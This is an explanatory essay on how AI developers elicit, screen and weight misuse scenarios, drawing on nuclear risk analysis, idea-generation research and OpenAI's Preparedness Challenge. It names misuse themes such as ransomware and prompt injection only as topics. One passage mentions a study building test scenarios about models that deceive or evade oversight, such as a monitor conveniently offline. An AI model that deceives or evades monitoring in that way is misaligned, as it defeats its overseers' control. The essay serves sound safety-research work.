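# Eliciting novel and plausible misuse scenarios for frontier AI

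## What makes a misuse scenario both novel and probable?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A model that can write software and explain scientific papers can also help someone commit fraud, break into a computer network or prepare an attack. AI developers call such deliberate harmful use "misuse". Before releasing a model, developers decide which kinds of misuse to test for and which safeguards to build. They work from scenarios because, by the time real cases appear, the harm has already happened. A misuse scenario describes how a particular kind of actor could use a particular model capability to cause harm.

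A threat model is a developer's working account of who might cause a harm, how, and what the AI contributes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modeling as the branch of risk modeling that deals with an adversary who intends the harm. Threat models cover only what somebody has already thought of, so developers look for scenarios that are missing from their lists but likely enough to deserve a test. OpenAI (2023), for example, asked the public for the "most unique, while still being probable" catastrophic misuse of its models. Whether these two requirements contradict each other depends on what the words mean, a question that risk analysts, many of them from the nuclear industry, have worked on for decades.

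### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? One set of answers forms a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and a measure x of the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

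They rejected the common shortcut of defining risk as probability times consequence. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 10 chance of harming 100 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming 100,000. Both give ten expected victims, but they call for very different preparations. The second is a tail scenario, one with low probability and very large harm, and the expected number of victims doesn't distinguish it from the first. The US National Academies' report *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question about the time horizon. A 5% chance is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a year or a decade.

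Most novel scenarios have no track record, so it may be unclear what a probability of "5%" means for one of them. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. They defined the probability scale with a lottery basket. If it holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, "probability 0.632" means the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower, and the same person can then use the number for a one-off event. On this view, a lack of data is a reason to use probabilities. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, went further and held that the evidence alone should determine the number, whatever the analyst's mood or personality. This is an ideal, since experts on AI misuse hold different pieces of evidence and interpret them differently.

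A list of scenarios is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick discussed a critic's objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American estimate of accident risks at nuclear power plants. The critic argued that possible scenarios are infinite and any analysis is finite, so the worry is about the scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since every alternative has unlisted scenarios too. They proposed adding a row labelled "other" to the table of scenarios and giving it a probability like the rest. Analysts know that nothing in "other" has happened yet, because they would have given it its own row if it had. They can use that evidence to estimate the row's probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

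A record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety for AI misuse than for reactors. If events of some unlisted type arrive at a constant rate, three years without one are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as about one a year. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, because each new model changes what an actor can do, and misuse is more likely than a reactor accident to go unnoticed. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the probability in the "other" row large, but it cannot test for misuse it has not specified. Eliciting a new scenario moves one possibility from "other" into its own row, so that the developer can test for it.

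The goal in Kaplan's later paper is to find the complete set of scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". Finding the important ones is more reachable, but no single procedure is likely to achieve even that. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) pointed out in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods of identifying scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem.

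### Novel, new, plausible, probable

Whether a scenario is novel depends on what the person judging it already knows. Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the same point about risk with a man in Los Angeles who doesn't know that somebody has put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would say it is safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would say it is very risky. A scenario is novel to a developer if it is absent from the lists the developer works from, even if a fraud investigator in another country sees it every week. It is new to the world only if nobody anywhere has described it or done it.

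*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) similarly sorts extreme surprises into three types: events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the analysts but known to other people, and events the analysts knew about but dismissed because they judged the probability negligible. Developers have to invent scenarios of the first type, but they can learn about the second by talking to the right outsiders, which is probably their easiest source of novel scenarios. Scenarios of the third type have already been identified and need a better probability estimate.

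A scenario is plausible if a credible chain of causes leads from the actor to the harm, regardless of how likely anyone is to complete it. *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2014) gives two examples that separate plausibility from probability, both from the planning of a nuclear waste store in the Nevada desert. Analysts could drop a hazard as implausible if it was not credible at the site, such as a tsunami in the interior of North America. They could also drop a plausible hazard, such as the impact of a massive meteor, by showing that its probability was below 1 in 100 million per year.

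Not everyone uses "plausible" this way. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, found a number of definitions of plausibility, most of which treat it as an expression of uncertainty, which puts it close to probability. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, warns that asking participants for plausible scenarios will not stretch their thinking if they hear "plausible" as "probable". An organiser who wants tail scenarios and asks for "plausible" ones may therefore never receive them.

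A misuse scenario can be both novel and probable. Novelty depends on whether the scenario is already on a given list, while probability is a judgment about how likely it is to happen. The two would conflict only if "novel" meant "unlikely", and the definition of novelty doesn't require that.

Novel scenarios are on average less probable, because people who write lists tend to put the likely things down first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 50 probable types of misuse and 1,000 improbable ones, and that a developer has listed 45 of the probable types and 100 of the improbable. Of the 905 types left over, five are probable, so one picked at random has about a 1 in 180 chance of being probable. Those five are worth finding, but a search that rewards only novelty will mostly return the other 900.

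### Why every added detail lowers the probability

Most misuse scenarios require several things to go right for the attacker. The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. Take five steps: someone forms the intention, gets useful help from a model, obtains what the plan requires, carries it out, and is not stopped in time. If each has a probability of 0.6, the path has

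0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

Although every step is more likely than not, the whole scenario has only about a 1 in 13 chance (0.08) of happening. Adding a detail with an even chance of being true, such as that the actor used to work for the target, lowers the probability to 0.04. An extra detail can never raise the probability, and leaves it unchanged only if the detail was already certain given the rest of the scenario. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

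The same calculation can illustrate uplift, which developers use to mean the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done, that AI assistance causes. If a model raises the probability of success at one of the five steps from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of completing the path rises from 0.08 to 0.12, an uplift of four percentage points. If it raises all five to 0.9, the probability of completing the path rises to 0.59. Testing the model's ability at only one step cannot distinguish these cases. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output.

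A low product of step probabilities can also mislead. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), a method for scoring AI risks, requires assessors to allow for dependence between steps and for the number of opportunities. Both corrections can be large. Suppose half of all would-be attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps with probability 0.9, while the other half are unskilled and pass each with probability 0.3. The average for each step is 0.6, and multiplying the five averages gives about 0.08. But skilled attackers complete the path 59% of the time and unskilled ones almost never, so the overall probability is about 0.30, nearly four times that product. The number of attempts also matters. If twenty people independently attempt a path that each has a 0.08 chance of completing, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%.

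It therefore makes little sense to assign a probability to a single story. A sufficiently detailed account of any future event has a probability close to zero, even if the event is nearly certain to happen in some form. Ranking stories by probability would then mostly rank them by how little detail they contain. Kaplan and Garrick noticed that the rows in their own table were categories, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. They added that the categories should not overlap, so that no event is counted twice.

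The proposed regulation for the Nevada nuclear waste store let planners ignore any event with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years. An analyst could get around this cutoff by defining 10,000 different earthquakes, one for each year. If a damaging earthquake had a 1 in 100 chance over the whole period, each yearly version would have about 1 chance in a million. All 10,000 would fall below the cutoff, although the chance of a damaging earthquake is a hundred times above it. Swift, Barr and colleagues (1999) therefore ruled, in *Feature, Event, and Process Screening and Scenario Development for The Yucca Mountain*, that nobody should define scenarios "artificially narrowly" to get them under the cutoff. A developer's staff could make the same mistake with misuse, even without bad intent, if they split one fraud into twenty variants and found each too unlikely to test.

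A scenario class is a better unit than a single story. Rechard and colleagues report that the US nuclear regulator defines a scenario class as a set of related scenarios similar enough to screen together. For AI misuse, scenarios that share an actor type, a method and a harm make a workable class. How broad to make the class is a matter of judgment. Swift and colleagues say that no level of detail is uniquely correct, and they advise using the coarsest level that still supports a sound technical argument. "Criminals misuse AI" is too coarse because its probability is 1 and it gives testers no guidance. Testers still need individual stories as concrete cases to try on the model, and they can use the probability of the class to judge how much the result matters.

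### Generating, screening and weighting

Finding scenarios that are both novel and probable involves generating candidates, screening them and weighting those that remain. Screening removes scenarios that have no credible causal path, duplicate an existing entry or would do too little harm to matter. Weighting assigns each remaining class of scenarios a probability and an estimate of harm, so that a developer can decide where to focus its effort.

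The waste-store project deliberately separated generating entries from screening them. Its staff pooled lists from several national programmes, had 1,573 entries by November 1998, and deleted nothing at that stage. Many entries were repeats, and one source list had as many entries for meteorite impact as it had participating programmes. Analysts started excluding entries only afterwards, and they had to record a reason each time. The separation makes sense because reviewers can dismiss a surplus candidate in a few minutes, but they can't screen or weight a scenario that nobody proposed.

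A method can therefore suit one task and fail at another. Red teaming looks for weaknesses in a system by acting as an adversary or misuser would. War games are similar. The National Academies say they help identify threats and give some information about how hard an attack would be, but do not directly assign probabilities to scenarios. A game typically follows only one of the many paths its players could have chosen.

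Analysts mostly assign probabilities to scenarios through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining expert judgments. (The similar phrase "capability elicitation" means getting a model to show what it can do.) The experts should be well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10% probability should happen. Analysts can check calibration with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn. Another common procedure is Delphi, a survey in rounds in which experts revise their anonymous answers after seeing those of the group. None of this tests whether an expert can think of new scenarios. Even an excellent forecaster may never propose one, and people who have unusual ideas may estimate their probabilities badly.

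The tasks still depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues argue that estimates need scenarios to give a comprehensive picture of risk, and that scenarios alone cannot support real trade-offs. They found that most existing work on AI risk handles the two separately, and that what researchers quantify depends more on which measurements exist than on which causal paths matter most. A probable scenario can therefore go unquantified because no benchmark covers it.

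## What do crowds and language models produce when asked for new threats?

OpenAI asked for the "most unique, while still being probable" misuse in its Preparedness Challenge, an open contest that accepted entries until December 31, 2023. The company wanted to find risks it had overlooked and to recruit people for its new Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The contest is a useful case because OpenAI published its question, its grading criteria and a summary of the answers.

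### The Preparedness Challenge

OpenAI asked entrants to imagine that they were a malicious actor with unrestricted access to four of its tools. Whisper transcribed speech, Voice turned text into speech, GPT-4V was a language model that could also interpret images, and DALL·E 3 generated pictures. In OpenAI's example, the actor uses such tools for social engineering, tricking workers at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware that lets the attacker shut down the power grid. Entrants gave two answers, of up to 20 and 100 words, and could link to a PDF of up to three pages. In another part, they imagined that they had joined the Preparedness team and gave two answers of up to 300 and 150 words. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for its models.

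OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages, chose ten winners and published the topics of nine. These were impeding patients' access to medical care, interfering with patients' doses, causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country, crashing planes by radio interference, running ransomware attacks at scale, finding targets for blackmail and scams, identifying private information people had revealed in public settings, reverse-engineering classified information, and slipping instructions into a model's input to get dangerous answers. Some of these were novel only in a narrow sense. Ransomware was already a large criminal business, and cybersecurity was already one of OpenAI's risk categories. OpenAI wrote that the exercise had identified new types of risk but didn't say which ones.

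The graders assessed technical rigor, uniqueness, the scale of potential damage and clarity. These criteria did not include probability, although the entry form had asked for it. The announcement of the winners described the aim as "plausible" risks. Technical rigor is the criterion closest to probability, but a rigorous entry shows only that a scenario is plausible. OpenAI also praised the top entries for showing the advantage of their approach over one without AI, which is a form of uplift. Judging by these criteria, the contest generated and screened scenarios and left weighting them by probability for later.

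Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious actors more persuasive. Their threat models included online radicalization, polarization and political influence, none of which appears in the nine published topics. The uniqueness criterion probably explains their absence, because an entry that resembles most of the others can't score well on it.

Entrants had several reasons to converge on persuasion. The example on the form was about persuading people by deception. The form also referred to the risk categories on OpenAI's blog, which listed "individualized persuasion" first. Tools that talk, write and draw are more obviously suited to persuasion than to chemistry, for example. Many countries were also about to hold elections in 2024, and AI-made disinformation was often in the news. All entrants saw the same form, so we can't tell from their answers how much each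 reason mattered. The 70% also doesn't measure how probable such misuse was. Many entrants may have judged independently, and correctly, that persuasion was the most likely misuse of these tools, or they may have read the same articles. An organiser could test the effect of the example by randomly giving entrants different examples, or none, and comparing their answers.

### How examples narrow the search

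Psychologists have run that kind of comparison with easier tasks. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) gave 94 students 20 minutes to draw new toys and 20 minutes to draw new creatures for an imaginary planet. About half of the students first looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. Students who had seen them put tails on 37% of their own creatures and antennae on 17%, compared with 15% and 5% for the other students. Both groups drew about three creatures per person, so the examples changed what people drew but not how much. The effect varied by feature. All the example toys used electronics, but electronics were about equally common in both groups' toys.

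In a second experiment, putting 23 minutes of another task between the examples and the drawing did not significantly weaken the effect. In a third, telling students to make their ideas very different from the examples didn't help either. The word "unique" in OpenAI's question may therefore have done little to offset the influence of the example that followed it.

People can also pick up a theme from examples without copying any detail. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed participants example creatures whose shared features all suggested hostility. The participants then gave their own creatures hostile features that none of the examples had. Similarly, an entrant in OpenAI's contest could have written about deceiving people without mentioning power grids or infrastructure workers.

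The example is unlikely to explain the whole 70%. The example creatures raised the share of drawings with tails by 22 percentage points. If the example here had raised the share of entries about persuasion by as much, 48% of entrants would have chosen persuasion without it. Drawing creatures is very different from describing threats, so this is only a rough guide to how large the effect could be.

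Examples are also useful because they show entrants what format and how much detail the organiser wants. *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work* (Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer, 2012) found benefits when people saw examples early and often. An organiser could keep some of that benefit by showing each entrant one example picked at random from a varied set. Entrants would still drift toward their example, but in different directions.

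### The arithmetic of the best idea

A developer that collects misuse scenarios mainly needs the few most important ones, since reviewers can quickly discard the rest. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, developed a theory based on this point for companies looking for new products. They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality, so the expected quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and the spread in quality. The quality of the ideas an organisation ends up with also depends on how well it can recognise the best ones. For misuse scenarios, "quality" can mean importance, which combines probability and harm.

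Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of n independent ideas is

E[best of n] = μ + σ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The step from 10 ideas to 100 gains a full standard deviation, while the next 900 ideas together gain only 0.7.

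A varied crowd can produce a better best idea than a much larger uniform one, because the spread multiplies m(n). With an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected best of 1,000 ideas is 8.2. With the same average and a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected best of 100 ideas is 8.8. An organiser who admits only recognised experts may raise the average but still get a worse best idea if the experts think alike.

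The normal distribution may understate the value of collecting many scenarios, since the harm from misuse ranges over many orders of magnitude. If each standard deviation multiplied the harm by ten, the worst of 1,000 scenarios would typically be about five times as harmful as the worst of 100.

All of this assumes independent draws. If 1,000 entries contain only 100 distinct ideas, the expected best is that of 100 draws. If the qualities of any two entries have a correlation of ρ, perhaps because their writers used the same sources, the expected gain over the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 entries have the same expected best as only 50 to 60 independent ones. Poor selection reduces the gain even more. If the judges' scores have a correlation of r with true quality, their top-ranked entry is expected to be only r · m(n) standard deviations above the average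 in quality.

| Number of entries | Best entry, all independent | Best entry, nine in ten are duplicates | Best entry, correlation of 0.5 between entries | Entry ranked first by judges with r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.00 | 1.09 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 2.29 | 0.65 |

*Expected quality, in standard deviations above the average.*

The last column is close to what Girotra and colleagues found when groups ranked their own ideas. The correlation between those rankings and independent judges' ratings was below 0.2. OpenAI asked each entrant for only the "most unique" misuse they could think of, so entrants made the first selection themselves. Asking for five and letting the graders choose might have worked better, though judges also have biases, including a tendency to mark down novelty.

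### Working alone, working together and asking outsiders

A contest has one clear advantage over a workshop because its participants work alone. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, compared four people brainstorming together for 15 minutes with four people who worked separately and whose lists the researchers pooled, counting repeated ideas once. The participants were German schoolboys, and the topic was relations between Germans and immigrant workers. The groups averaged 24 to 32 different ideas, depending on the instructions, while the pooled individuals averaged 65 to 84. The groups had two or three ideas that scored well on both originality and feasibility, and the pooled individuals had six to 13.

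Each of these averages comes from only three groups, but the pattern is well established. Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 earlier experiments, and in 18 of them people working alone had more ideas between them than groups did. The four exceptions all used pairs. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), a meta-analysis, found that groups did worse in both quantity and quality, especially larger groups.

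The main cause seems to be waiting for a turn to speak. In their last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with lights that showed when another group member was talking. Students who had to stay silent while another person's light was on produced 38 to 46 ideas per group of four, even when they couldn't hear the others. Students who could ignore the lights produced 103 per group, about as many as those with no lights. People in a workshop can avoid most of this loss by writing their ideas down before anyone speaks.

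Fear of judgment also makes people produce fewer ideas. Diehl and Stroebe told some students working alone that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas, or that psychology classes would watch a video of the session. These students produced roughly half as many ideas as the others. OpenAI's entrants described serious crimes to a company that had said it would look for job candidates among the top contenders. Some may have held back their stranger ideas, and an organiser could test this by offering anonymity.

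Groups may still be useful after people have worked alone. Girotra and colleagues had 44 product-design students work in groups of four, either together for 30 minutes or alone for ten minutes and then together for 20. Starting alone produced about three times as many ideas, and both the average quality and the quality of the top five were higher. Ideas that built on a previous idea were worse on average. The result for the best ideas is less certain than the result for the number of ideas, because MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* described an earlier report by the same researchers which found that teams working together did better at producing the best ideas.

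People working separately could waste their effort by having the same ideas. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from students in five courses, and asked raters to mark ideas that were essentially identical. Depending on the course and on how many raters had to agree, between 69% and 96% of the ideas were unique. They then estimated how many different ideas such students would ever produce, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Someone who keeps catching fish in a lake and putting them back will catch the same ones again sooner if the lake holds few. If there are T equally likely ideas, N attempts should find

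u = T · (1 − e^(−N/T))

different ones. In the course with the narrowest brief, technology for classrooms, 311 ideas included 271 different ones, which gives a T of about 1,100. The broader briefs gave estimates between about 2,100 and 2,700. A few hundred entries had therefore covered only a small part of what the same students could have produced.

Kornish and Ulrich also found that ideas similar to many others tended to get higher ratings than unusual ones. If this holds for misuse, a theme that many entrants choose deserves some extra weight, even though it isn't novel. However, the ratings are weak evidence about threats because they came from fellow students and measured appeal.

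The quality of ideas also depends on who takes part. Poetz and Schreier (2012), in *The Value of Crowdsourcing*, compared ideas for baby products from a company's own professionals with ideas from its customers. Company executives, who didn't know where each idea came from, rated the customers' ideas higher for novelty and benefit to the user, and somewhat lower for feasibility. Ideas from people outside an AI developer may follow the same pattern. A nurse or a bank clerk may know about weaknesses that no AI researcher would think of, but overestimate a model's ability to exploit them. Lower feasibility is tolerable at this stage because the developer's own staff can check it.

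### Crowds that write scenarios about AI

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, recruited residents of the European Union through an online panel to write about how generative AI could harm the news environment. They collected 156 scenarios, a third each from news consumers, content creators and technology developers. Each participant wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, with a plot and a main character from the participant's own group. Participants earned £11, plus a £2 bonus if their story was in the best tenth. The researchers told them that the stories would be judged on how creative, specific, believable and plausible they were. The researchers rejected 20 stories as off-topic and 17 more that showed signs of being rushed or written by a language model, which left 119.

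The three groups noticed different things. The researchers listed 39 specific harms under seven headings, including labor, legal rights and security. Only five came up in all three groups, and 17 came up in just one. For example, only technology developers wrote about hacking, and only news consumers wrote about mental harm. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because each group had about 40 people and a harm that one person mentions can appear in only one group. Even so, asking only the technology developers would have produced a shorter list. Most of these harms are side effects of AI in journalism, so the study is better evidence about the method than about misuse.

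In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used the resulting list of 50 harms to test GPT-4 on the same task. They first gave the model only the ten broad themes and asked for ten scenarios on each. The results clustered heavily. Under "well-being", nine of the ten scenarios involved mental harm and none involved physical harm, which the human writers had included. Trustworthiness was the only theme for which the model covered every harm on the list. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their list pooled the ideas of 119 people.

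The researchers then named each of the 50 harms, and GPT-4 wrote adequate scenarios for 39 of them. In several of the failed cases, it wrote about fake news and bias instead. It also failed to write about discrimination, which the researchers suspected was due to content moderation. Moderation would be a greater obstacle to eliciting scenarios of deliberate misuse, though a developer can use an internal version of its model without the usual refusals. Later models follow instructions far better than the GPT-4 of early 2024, so the 11 failures are weak evidence about current systems. The clustering matters more, because a model that needs to be given the name of each harm can't add new harms to the list.

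The 234 Americans who rated GPT-4's scenarios gave them an average of 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility. The ratings show that GPT-4 could write a convincing story about a given harm, not how likely that harm is.

### Can language models replace the crowd?

In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) compared a crowd directly with a language model. They ran a contest for business ideas that would reduce waste, which attracted 125 human entrants, and had GPT-4 produce competing ideas from human-written prompts. Three hundred outside evaluators judged 234 of the solutions and rated the human ideas more novel, both on average and at the top of the range, and the AI-assisted ideas more valuable and better overall.

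Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) got the opposite result on novelty. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, specialists in language technology wrote research ideas, and other specialists reviewed these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. Selection may explain part of the difference between the studies. The model generated about 4,000 candidates on each topic and a ranking step picked the best, whereas each human contributed one idea. Only about 200 of the 4,000 candidates were distinct. By the arithmetic above, the best of 4,000 independent ideas should be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 200 about 2.7.

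The model's lead on novelty did not hold up when people carried out the ideas. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 specialists, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers scored the papers, the scores for the model's ideas had fallen more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. Nobody can responsibly carry out a misuse scenario to test it, but developers can test single steps safely and ask specialists about the rest. They should expect some scenarios that seemed impressive as written to fail these checks.

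Repetition is the larger problem, and using several models may not solve it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked a wide range of language models open-ended questions from real users. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave very similar answers. Asking several models for threats is therefore unlikely to produce independent samples.

Researchers have tried two approaches to reducing repetition. Boussioux and colleagues had the model produce ideas one after another, with instructions to make each different from the earlier ones, and this worked better than independent attempts. Telling people to be different didn't help in the experiments of Smith and colleagues, so language models may respond better to this instruction than humans do. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, took the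 opposite approach for a set of more than 1,000 test scenarios about models that deceive or evade oversight. They don't show the generating model earlier scenarios, because they expect it would write minor variations on them. A separate model rejects drafts that are too similar to accepted ones and checks for repeated plot devices, such as a monitoring system that happens to be offline. The evidence is stronger for Boussioux and colleagues' approach, because they compared it with independent generation. A duplicate check could also be added to their approach, since it works with any generator.

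A program can also generate scenarios without a language model. The system *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. An analyst describes the starting situation and lists the possible events, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it causes. The program then searches all sequences up to a set length and returns one scenario for each distinct outcome. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures.

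The researchers tested the program on conflicts among six countries, starting from the situation on January 1, 2021 and allowing up to five events. The scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war in the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. But the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had started, so hindsight may have influenced which events they made possible. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

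For misuse, such a program could systematically check whether a developer has overlooked a combination of known actors, capabilities and targets. Language models and crowds are better suited to providing its inputs, because they can suggest methods that nobody has yet entered as possible events, which the program can't do.

Human crowds are also becoming less independent of language models. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a later open machine-learning contest where the vast majority of participants mentioned using AI agents. Many entries were small changes to the leading ones. Participants could build on each other's work, so AI was not the only reason for the similarity. But if OpenAI repeated its Preparedness Challenge today, many entries would probably come from the same few models. Kieslich and colleagues tried to prevent model-written answers by blocking pasting into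 the answer box, but a determined entrant could still retype one.

### Estimating what is still missing

Counting the ideas that came up only once gives an estimate of how much a search has missed. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War. If n entries include f₁ classes that exactly one entry names, the chance that the next entry names a new class is approximately

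P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

If a contest gets 300 entries, each describing one scenario class, and 30 of them describe a class that no other entry does, then the next entry has about a 10% chance of describing a new class. This is because if we pick one of the 300 at random and treat it as the last to arrive, its class is new only if none of the other 299 describes it, which is true of 30 entries in 300.

If ten further classes came up exactly twice, the estimate's 95% range would be roughly 5% to 15%. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao showed that the number of classes still missing is at least about f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of classes that came up twice. Here that is 900 / 20, or 45 classes. So the next entry has a 10% chance of naming one of at least 45 missing classes, each rare among this crowd's ideas.

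The 10% applies only if entrants work independently and the next one comes from the same population and answers the same question. A contest that rewards uniqueness encourages people to avoid common answers, which raises the number of one-off entries, so its figure does not apply to a contest with different rules. If entrants copy each other or use the same language model, repeated answers make the search look more complete than it is.

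The result also depends on how broadly the analyst defines a class. In Kornish and Ulrich's set of 311 classroom-technology ideas, 68% had no match when 70% of the raters had to agree that two ideas were identical. When half of the raters were enough, the figure fell to 25%, and the estimated chance of a new idea fell with it. An organiser should define a class before counting, and have two people sort the entries separately to see whether they agree.

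The estimate concerns what people will write, not what attackers will do. A class that nobody in the crowd would think of doesn't affect the count, however probable it is. If the figure is low, more entries from the same crowd will add little, and a developer's money is better spent on asking different people, such as fraud investigators or hospital staff.

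## Which biases distort how people imagine and judge scenarios?

Fraud investigators and hospital staff may know of misuse that a developer has missed. But like everyone else, they judge how likely it is partly by what they can remember and imagine. Psychologists have studied the resulting errors since the early 1970s. People tend to overrate a vividly described scenario and underrate whatever the description leaves out.

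### Availability

People who rely on the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 participants chose first place for most of them. It's easier to think of words that start with K than words with K in third place. In 2016 the replication project Many Labs 3 repeated the test with about 2,900 people and got the same result.

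The same error affects judgments of danger. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), students and members of a civic organisation estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Any set of noisy estimates would show some of that pattern, so comparing causes that are about equally common gives better evidence. Tornadoes and lightning each killed roughly 100 people a year, but the average estimates were 564 for tornadoes and 91 for lightning. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) adds that two newspapers had reported 36 and 25 tornado deaths over the months sampled, but only one and zero lightning deaths. Across all 41 causes, estimates correlated at about 0.7 with the number of deaths reported in the newspapers. News coverage may have shaped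 the estimates, or editors may have printed what readers already worried about.

A developer's staff could make the same mistake if they read about voice-cloning scams every week but never about misuse that its victims don't notice. They couldn't rely on their confidence to detect the mistake. In a follow-up, 30% of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicides were more common than suicides, when suicides were more common. Before a second experiment, participants heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and calibration. The share of answers with odds of about 50 to 1 or more fell from over half to about a third, but only 83% of those answers were correct, when it should have been at least 98%.

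The number of examples an organiser asks for can also affect how experts judge probability. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) reviewed 263 studies in which people listed either a few or many examples of something and then made a related judgment. For instance, people asked to list many occasions on which they were assertive often rate themselves as less assertive, apparently because the last few were hard to recall. How easy the task felt accounted for a third to a half of the effect, and correcting for unpublished studies shrank the effect by up to a third. An expert who has just struggled to list ten ways to commit a crime may therefore give that crime a lower probability than one who easily listed two. An organiser can avoid this by having one group list the scenarios and another estimate their probabilities.

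### The conjunction fallacy

Adding a detail can't make a scenario more probable, but it often makes the scenario seem more probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. In a similar pair of questions, the forecasters' estimates were 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices.

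A motive can also make a crime seem more likely. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked four possible police conclusions by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When that conclusion included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Misuse scenarios usually include a motive too, and reviewers should expect it to make them seem more plausible than they are.

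The two averages are inconsistent, but we can't tell from them which is further from the truth. The forecasters may have overrated the Polish scenario, or the other group may have underrated a break in relations because nothing in their question reminded them of how one might come about.

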